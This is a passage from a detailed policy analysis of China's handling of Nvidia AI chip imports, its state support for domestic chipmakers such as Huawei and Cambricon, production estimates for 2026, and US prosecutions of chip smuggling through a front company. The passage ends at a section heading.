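ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have together ordered more than three million units of a similar card, the RTX PRO 5500, at a total list price above $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese orders total more than six million, at least twice what Nvidia expects to make for all customers in 2027, and one source said some partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so these figures probably overstate demand. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with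 the conclusion officials reached in 2025. Kwon says the companies want the cards mainly for running finished models, which is where the government most wants them to use Chinese chips. Commercial shipments should begin in early 2027, but Chinese regulators could still stop them.

### The antitrust case

On 15 September 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. The authority had approved the purchase in 2020 on several conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying the Chinese market on fair terms.

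The authority did not say what Nvidia had done wrong. The violation probably concerned the supply condition, since US law has barred Nvidia from selling its best products to Chinese customers. If so, one Chinese regulator was pursuing Nvidia for selling too little to China while another was telling companies not to buy.

The case looks more like leverage over Washington than a limit on purchases, since it did not stop anyone from buying chips. The authority opened it a week after the American chip controls of December 2024 and announced its finding while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. The law allows a fine of up to 10% of a year's sales. After the Busan meeting, the White House listed the end of such investigations among China's concessions.

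### State-funded data centres

Within a week of the Busan meeting, Reuters reported that the government had issued a broader restriction, telling new data centres that received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters could not establish whether the order covered the whole country or only some provinces.

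State money goes into a large share of China's AI data centres, so the order closed much of the market to Nvidia and its American rivals AMD and Intel. It still let private companies use foreign chips in data centres they paid for themselves.

### The H200 in 2026

In January 2026, as BIS set the terms for H200 sales, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip could not enter the country. Other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. In late January Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, but hardly any arrived for another six months. On 14 July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200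 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that the total included Hong Kong.

American licensing may explain some of that delay, but it explains much less of what happened later. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Kessler later pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

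The Chinese government relaxed its position slightly in July. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and that self-sufficiency remained the goal.

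By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but the Chinese government wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland but is treated as part of China under US export rules. A licensed H200 in Hong Kong has therefore cleared US controls but still needs Chinese approval to enter the mainland.

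About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If both that figure and Kessler's testimony are right, nearly all of them arrived after mid-July. Companies cannot run them in Hong Kong because it lacks the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At Nvidia's rating of 700 watts each, the chips would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

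Far fewer chips have reached the mainland with Chinese approval. One of AsiaOne's sources said "several" major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If several means between three and six, the total is 30,000 to 60,000, plus an unknown but apparently small number that came through intermediaries. A company with 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in nine or ten months if it used them for nothing else. That is useful but slow for a developer trying to keep up with the American laboratories.

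In early December 2026 there were still no reports that Beijing had approved large-scale imports. Nvidia does not seem to expect approval soon. In its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, it assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia made the same assumption in earlier forecasts, so this may be mostly caution.

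### Why the government holds back

The evidence best supports the simplest explanation, that the government is reserving customers for Chinese chipmakers. The order on state-funded data centres did this openly. The July guidance on the H200 is stronger evidence, because it let companies buy American chips for training models, which Chinese chips do badly, and steered them to domestic chips for running models. Officials would have had no reason to make that distinction if they only wanted to keep Nvidia out.

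Chinese chipmakers need customers to find faults in their software, as well as for revenue. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and would have to rewrite and debug a good deal of code to use another company's chips. Developers who can get enough Nvidia chips have little reason to do that work. Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases force some of them to switch, but also leave companies short of computing power, because Huawei and its rivals cannot yet make enough chips to fill the gap.

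Jensen Huang has said that American restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's AI data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Chinese policy is also partly responsible for that decline. James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken the market. But the orders for the RTX PRO 5500 suggest that many customers would buy from Nvidia again if they could.

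Beijing may also limit purchases because it fears being cut off later. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 with almost no warning, and could withdraw H200 licences in the same way. Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO in November 2026 raised fears that Washington would tighten the controls (Ng, 2026, *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*). Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times also expected tighter controls, which they thought could prompt more domestic innovation (Zhang, 2026, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*).

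Fear of another American export ban is, by itself, a reason to stockpile chips while they are on sale, because chips already in a data centre keep working after a ban. It justifies limiting purchases only if officials worry about long-term dependence on Nvidia's products and software. In practice, that worry is very close to wanting to protect domestic chipmakers, and officials could easily hold both views. The chips stored in Hong Kong may serve as a reserve close to Shenzhen that a new ban would not affect, though there is no direct evidence that anyone planned this.

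The backdoor explanation fits the facts less well. If officials believed Nvidia could shut down its chips remotely, they would have little reason to let ByteDance and Tencent each install 10,000 and train models on them. A chip in Hong Kong is no safer from remote shutdown than one in Shanghai. The concern is more convincing for government and military systems, where even a small risk might be unacceptable, and the 2025 notices did single out government work.

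Some observers think the refusals were a bargaining tactic. China turned down the H20, and four months later Trump offered the much stronger H200. But Nvidia was also lobbying hard for that decision, so the timing is weak evidence for the theory. China's behavior in 2026 is harder to explain as bargaining, because it still kept most of the chips out when Washington made its concession. Officials could be holding out for the B200, but they have not publicly asked for it.

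### What refusal does to the black market

When Beijing blocks the purchase of a chip that US rules allow, the company that wanted it still needs computing power. It can buy Chinese chips, rent computing power abroad or turn to smugglers, who can also supply more powerful chips that US rules prohibit. One B200 has the total processing performance of about 15 H20s, so one smuggled eight-B200 server could replace about 120 H20s for training. The advantage is smaller for running models, because a B200 reads its memory only about twice as fast as an H20.

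Beijing's limits on H200 purchases are more likely to help smugglers than its limits on H20 purchases, because Chinese chips can take over much of the work the H20 did well but are a poor substitute for the H200 in training.

While Washington banned H20 sales to China, from April to July 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips, according to the Financial Times. Black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban, which suggests that buyers treated legal H20s and smuggled chips as alternatives. Chinese restrictions then kept the H20 out again, which should have pushed black-market demand back up, but Epoch AI says it is unclear whether this happened. Its quarterly estimates cannot resolve this, because Epoch assumed in its model that the largest dealers could sell more only during the American ban.

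The evidence for 2026 is better. By the end of October, dealers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, nearly as many H100-equivalents as Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled into China through 2025. The price would very likely have been lower if the government had let those chips in. But the higher price does not show that more smuggled chips were arriving, because American prosecutors had broken up several large smuggling operations, and a smaller supply would also have raised prices.

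Some black-market demand would remain even if China opened its border completely. On 21 October Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US Entity List, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, the procurement notice did not include the cards' origin or whether they had arrived. The January rule bars blacklisted buyers, so the university could not expect to get H200s legally whatever Chinese customs decided. Companies that want Blackwell chips are in a similar position, and dealers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server.

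## How the state is building a domestic chip supply

The Chinese government has been paying to build a domestic chip industry since 2014, eight years before the US controls on AI chips. It buys shares in chip companies, exempts some of them from tax and subsidises electricity for their customers. It also reserves part of the market for them by barring foreign chips from new state-funded data centres, which then need Chinese replacements. Demand for Chinese AI chips now exceeds production, mainly because Chinese companies cannot make or import enough of the fast memory that the chips need.

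### The national investment fund

The state's largest instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The government raised about 139 billion yuan for its first phase in 2014, 204 billion for the second in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) for the third in May 2024. The Finance Ministry is the biggest contributor to the third phase, with about 17%. Six large state banks together put in 114 billion yuan, and much of the rest came from state investment companies, several owned by local governments.

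The Big Fund buys shares rather than making grants. A chipmaker that takes the money doesn't have to repay it but gives the fund part ownership, and the fund's managers can decide which factories and toolmakers get to expand. The third phase runs for 15 years, long enough for a plant to be built and start earning money.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker and the main domestic manufacturer of Huawei's AI chips. The Big Fund and four other investors owned 49% of one of its manufacturing subsidiaries, in Beijing. In June 2026, SMIC bought them out with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, making the Big Fund its third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). SMIC got no new cash from the deal, but it now owns the whole subsidiary. The fund now holds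 shares in a listed company, which are much easier to sell than its stake in the subsidiary.

Some of the state's money has gone to waste. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and several colleagues. Local governments have also made mistakes. Wuhan backed a chip plant with a planned cost of 128 billion yuan that collapsed without producing a chip.

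Beijing also wants insurers and companies to supply what officials call "patient capital". In July 2026 the state-owned insurer China Life committed 4.999 billion yuan to a new 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to Li's *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (2026). A month earlier, investors had set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund. An affiliate of the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) took 30%, a Shanghai government fund 20%, an Alibaba affiliate about 10% and the toolmaker AMEC nearly 8%, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. In October AMEC joined another such fund, worth 2.5 billion yuan, alongside two chip designers and state investors from Shanghai and Kunshan, according to 东方财富网's *三家科创板上市半导体公司+沪昆两地国资 组建25亿元私募股权投资基金* (2026). These funds tie toolmakers,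 chipmakers and customers to one another, but the three together equal only about 3% of the Big Fund's third phase.

### The five-year plan and tax breaks

In its October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. The proposals did not set a budget or a percentage target for chips. They work indirectly, because ministries, provinces and state banks use the plan to guide what they finance, and local officials advance their careers partly by delivering on it.

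The tax system gives chipmakers more definite help. Under a 2020 State Council policy, a plant that makes chips at 28 nanometres or finer is exempt from the usual 25% corporate income tax for ten years, provided the company will operate for more than 15. The central and local governments forgo the revenue. A plant that loses money gains nothing from the exemption, so the policy rewards companies that have got through the early years, when most chip plants need help the most.

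### Electricity for data centres

Provincial and city governments pay part of the power bill for data centres that use Chinese chips, but not for those that run on foreign ones. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased their subsidies and were cutting bills by up to half for some large data centres. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained about the cost of running domestic chips, which reportedly used 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output.

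A data centre that needs 50% more electricity than it would with H20s, but gets it at half price, pays a quarter less for power. The subsidy doesn't reduce the time companies' engineers spend adapting software. The three provinces already have cheap power and want the investment. The same subsidy would cost other provinces more.

### Procurement lists and Chinese tools

Government bodies and state-owned companies buy much of their computer equipment from lists of approved products. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had added AI chips, including some from Huawei and Cambricon, to such a list for the first time. This gives the chipmakers customers who cannot easily go elsewhere, at no expense to the ministry. The buyers have to pay higher prices or use slower machines.

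Officials also press chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. Later that month Reuters reported that companies seeking approval to build or expand a plant had to show, through their purchase tenders, that at least half of the equipment would be Chinese. No published regulation contains this rule. The rule benefits toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, which get orders and, more importantly, a chance to see how their machines perform in a working factory. The chipmakers bear the risk that an unproven tool will spoil their wafers.

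According to Reuters, officials relaxed the requirement to use Chinese tools on advanced production lines, where such tools were not yet available. AI chips are made on those lines, so the rule mainly affects plants that make older kinds of chips, at least for now.

### Design and fabrication

HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designs the AI chips that Huawei sells under the name Ascend. The main product of 2026 is the Ascend 950, which has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and memory beside them in the same package. Each die measures about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for each of the two dies in the previous chip, the 910C.

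Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because SMIC could not make enough large ones without defects. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model the yield, or share of good dies, is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. The same density of defects would leave a yield of only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die. Applying the formula to Huawei's designs gives about 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's. SMIC's real yields are secret, and designers can often switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest, so these numbers only illustrate why Huawei would accept a smaller die.

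Chipmakers use light to draw circuits on wafers. The most advanced plants use extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government granted a licence for one in 2018 but let it lapse the next year under American pressure. SMIC uses older machines, whose light has a longer wavelength and draws coarser lines. To draw finer lines, it exposes the same layer several times with different patterns, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from start to finish, against about three for comparable work at TSMC, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*.

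SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that two-to-one advantage through 2030.

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC also limits the number of chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, notes that the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C. He says this may be a sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier chips. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. If SMIC devoted all of it to Ascend, Huawei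 would get tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei is also building its own plants. The newsletter Geopolitechs cites a Financial Times report that three are under construction, with a combined capacity greater than SMIC's on comparable lines.

Both views can be right, since SMIC may have enough wafers and still make a poor version of a very large die. In 2026, Huawei seems to have run short of memory before silicon.

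### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Manufacturers shorten the wait with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024.

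Chinese companies expected the US to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI assumes most of these went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce HBM. SemiAnalysis expects its production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

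Lack of money probably isn't holding CXMT back. Memory has become scarce worldwide, and the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in October that CXMT expected to earn more than 130 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, equal to over a third of the Big Fund's third phase. If anything, high prices for ordinary memory may tempt the company to make less HBM, which is harder to produce.

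Huawei has designed its products around the shortage. It sells one version of the chip for each of the two stages in which a language model answers a question. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading its weights from memory for each piece. The 950PR, for reading prompts, has cheaper memory that moves 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, for writing answers and for training, has memory that moves 4 terabytes per second, which requires HBM or something close to it. Huawei designed the memory for both versions itself but has revealed little about who makes it, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

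### Packaging and large systems

Chinese companies are good at joining dies and memory into one package, because foreign chipmakers have sent them this work for decades. Huawei hopes to use that skill to get around SMIC's limits. Its technique, LogicFolding, stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors in the same area. Much of the equipment is free of export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one essential tool, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

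Huawei is trying to stack two layers of logic in phone chips, which are small and run cool. AI chips are harder to stack because they are several times larger and give off hundreds of watts of heat, and both layers must work for the chip to work. Huawei does not plan to use stacking in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked logic in 2028, made with a much finer process.

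In the meantime, Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips closely enough to work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. The system draws nearly four times the power of comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. This is one reason cheap electricity matters so much to the policy.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so data crossing the system passes through shared links that may be congested, and programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works. In its own release, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026),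 the company says customers will be able to combine such systems into much larger ones, and that a cluster of 256,000 cards is "currently being deployed and tested". At one chip per card, the cluster would have the computing power of about 130,000 H100s.

### Software

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA and Huawei's with CANN, a much less mature platform released in 2018. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. Software can matter as much as hardware. In tests by SemiAnalysis, one Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much output when a different program ran the model.

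Huawei has opened much of CANN's code to outside developers and set up a committee to guide it, as Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) describes. The Ascend 950 also supports CUDA's style of programming, so developers should have less to rewrite. Nvidia built much of its advantage by responding to years of developers' complaints, and Huawei can now expect similar feedback from the customers that Beijing sends it.

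### Huawei's output in 2026

Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China as a whole to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000. In December 2025, McGuire tested his argument against a figure of 800,000, which he considered very aggressive. Epoch AI has since estimated 800,000 for that year, so American officials may have been badly wrong about the number, though many of the chips contained foreign parts.

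Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, in the mix below. The last column converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its rated speed, as was done earlier for the Nvidia chips. The 950 is rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so its comparison uses 16-bit speeds, about 780 trillion operations per second for the 910C and 989 trillion for the H100.

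| Chip | Likely source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

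About 43% of the computing power comes from chips with foreign memory. Chips with Chinese HBM account for 14%, and they are the only kind Huawei can keep making at full quality if smuggling stops. The smuggling figures are the least reliable in the table. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, equal to half of the 2026 supply, according to The Straits Times. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, citing a component shortage.

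### The comparison with Nvidia

Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 by the same estimate, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. That gives the following comparison:

- Nvidia ships 5.9 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.9 times as many chips.
- Its average chip is worth 23 ÷ 5.9, or 3.9 H100s, and Huawei's 0.59, so each is about 6.6 times as powerful.
- The product of the two is about 26, which means Huawei supplies a little under 4% of the computing power that Nvidia does.

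If Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic output, as Epoch AI assumes, all Chinese chipmakers would supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's total. The 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong would add computing power equal to more than half of that domestic supply.

DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, though its rating implies 79%. Huawei compares better on memory speed. The 950DT reads its memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300, an improved Blackwell chip, but it also costs about half as much if Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 is right, so it offers about the same memory speed per dollar. The B300 offers more than three times as much computing power per dollar, but Chinese companies cannot buy it at the normal price. Smugglers ask at least 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, which is roughly $370,000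 per chip if the server holds eight. At that price, Huawei's chip offers more computing power per dollar.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, with about twice the performance of the 950 (Открытые системы, *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). McGuire and Epoch AI both made the widely repeated forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, but they seem to have assumed that Huawei would be selling the 950 for most of that year. Nvidia's chip would be closer to nine times as powerful as the 960DT. Releasing the 960DT earlier does not increase the supply of memory, however, and Huawei admitted at the launch that supply could not keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

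### Cambricon and other rivals

Cambricon, which designs AI chips in Beijing, lost money for years and made its first quarterly profit only in late 2024. In the first nine months of 2026 it earned 3.71 billion yuan on revenue of 9.53 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Its filing, 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), also lists 123 million yuan in one-off government grants, about 3% of the profit. Cambricon gains much more from customers who cannot buy from Nvidia than from such grants.

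Cambricon has told investors that it aims for at least 100 billion yuan of revenue over 2026 to 2028, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). If the last quarter of 2026 resembles the third, the company will have to more than triple its annual revenue in the next two years to reach that target. It holds 11.7 billion yuan of inventory, more than its nine-month revenue. China Securities Journal interprets this as an effort to secure manufacturing capacity and parts (中国证券报, 2026, *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元*). It also reports nine-month revenue of 15 billion yuan at Hygon, which makes ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and a revenue forecast of 2.5 to 3.1 billion yuan for the newcomer MetaX.

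Growth is fast but starts from a low base. Cambricon's revenue in the third quarter was about half a billion dollars, while Nvidia's was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October.

Huawei does not publish separate accounts for its chips, but according to Tom's Hardware it expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said in September that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. This is plausible because Nvidia can legally sell hardly anything there, but it does not indicate how much Nvidia hardware Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

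### Whether the controls sped this up

Chinese officials have long said that American blockades only make China more self-reliant. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. Beijing and Nvidia both want Washington to lift the controls, so neither is impartial, but their argument has some merit.

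The best evidence is on the demand side. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's software, and Cambricon had few large customers. In May 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. There is also a precedent from 2015, when the United States stopped Intel from supplying several Chinese supercomputing centres. A year later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors, although engineers had started on those processors well before the ban.

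China's ambition to make more of its own chips predates the US export controls. Beijing's early targets were to meet 40% of the country's chip needs from domestic production by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. The controls may have made that ambition easier to achieve, because money alone had achieved little. In 2020, factories in China supplied about 16% of the country's chip market, and Chinese-owned companies only about 6%, according to the research firm IC Insights. Most Chinese buyers still preferred foreign chips when they could get them.

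Huawei would very probably be a stronger competitor today if American sanctions in 2020 had not cut it off from TSMC, which made its Ascend 910 chip. Huawei launched the Ascend series in 2018, and the 910 outperformed the mainstream Nvidia chips of the time, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2025). Six years after the sanctions, Huawei's newest chip has half the processing power of an Nvidia product from 2022.

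Part of the growth since then came from evading the controls. Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese company, according to Epoch AI. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. McGuire puts the total at nearly three million dies in 2023 and 2024. A 910C takes two, so this was enough for up to 1.5 million chips, nearly twice as many as Huawei made in 2025. Counts of Ascend chips from those years therefore overstate China's manufacturing progress, because many of the dies were made in Taiwan.

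Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. Limits on selling finished chips to China give Huawei customers, while limits on tools, memory and foreign manufacturing keep it from making enough chips to supply them. At present the limits on production matter more, because Huawei sells everything it can make and has raised its prices, and more customers would not get it more memory. For the same reason, letting Nvidia sell H200s freely would probably not reduce Huawei's output in 2026 or 2027.

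Over a longer period it might, because chip companies plan factories around expected sales, and developers who have moved their code to CANN may not move it back. Geopolitechs argues that once buyers and developers have settled on domestic hardware, Nvidia will be shut out of the market even if both governments allow it to sell there. This is the strongest version of Huang's argument, but it concerns who will dominate the Chinese market later, and the controls' defenders care more about how much computing power China has now.

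Forecasts for 2028 differ widely. Bernstein Research, a brokerage, expects domestic capacity to exceed China's total demand by then, according to Forkast. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about one million H100-equivalents that year if it relies on Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's numbers, China could have a surplus only if its companies want far less computing power than their American rivals are buying, and their 2026 orders suggest that they do not. Epoch AI's forecast depends on CXMT's progress. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still below Nvidia's output in 2026.

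### Evidence from patents and company data

Few statistical studies test the claim directly. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in fields affected by American technology restrictions with those in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applicants' filings in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to the unaffected fields, while filings there by Chinese and other foreign applicants did not fall significantly. But Chinese companies filed fewer patents in overseas markets, perhaps because losing American customers gave them less reason to innovate. This is some evidence against a general acceleration of Chinese innovation, but the study covers many technologies besides chips, and a company may also file fewer patents in a country because it no longer expects to sell there.

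*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the scientific ideas behind patents filed in China to the countries that produced them. It concludes that Chinese innovation is becoming more self-reliant, so cutting China off from American science may do little to slow its inventors. But Chinese AI chips depend on foreign machines and memory, and patent citations provide very little information about those. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) measures how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied AI projects to work on them, using weekly data around four American policy dates, including the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. It therefore cannot show whether chip production increased.

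*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) matched American suppliers with Chinese customers that Washington had put under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover, and lost about $130 billion in market value. The dropped customers had to find other suppliers, which fits Huang's account of how the controls create demand. The study follows the American companies and does not measure how many of the lost orders Chinese factories could fill.

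## How restricted chips leave the legal supply chain

Chinese factories cannot yet make enough AI chips for the country's developers, so restricted American chips sell in China at a large premium. Nvidia supplies server makers and big cloud companies, and does not ship the restricted chips to China itself. A server maker typically mounts eight chips in one machine and sells it to a data centre operator or a dealer, who may resell it.

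Diversion tends to happen at one of these later sales. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that the leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). In the largest American case so far, though, two of the accused worked for a company that buys directly from Nvidia.

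Most of what is publicly known about smuggling methods comes from American criminal cases and customs records. Prosecutors' accounts are detailed because they draw on private messages and, in one case, camera footage, but the defence has mostly not answered them in court. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, and the others are legally presumed innocent.

### The front company

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send American AI servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw as a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of a listed American server maker. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker and "fixer". Prosecutors do not name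 the manufacturer, but the Associated Press identified it as Super Micro Computer, of San Jose, California, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in March that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the men's actions violated its policies.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers for customers in China who could not buy the servers openly. The two men allegedly directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in court papers, to order the servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, which made it a large customer for Super Micro, whose total sales were about $22 billion in the year to June 2025.

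The arrangement depended on the "end user", the organisation that would run the servers. In much of Southeast Asia at that time, a local company could buy them without a US licence if it had no Chinese parent and would not send them on to China. Naming a false end user could therefore make a forbidden sale look like one that needed no licence.

Super Micro had its own compliance staff to check for this. According to prosecutors, the defendants, including one of the company's founders, and Company-1's executives gave them falsified documents stating that Company-1 would use the servers. American export law relies heavily on sellers to know their customers, and a seller's compliance officers depend on its sales staff for much of that information.

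### The route to China

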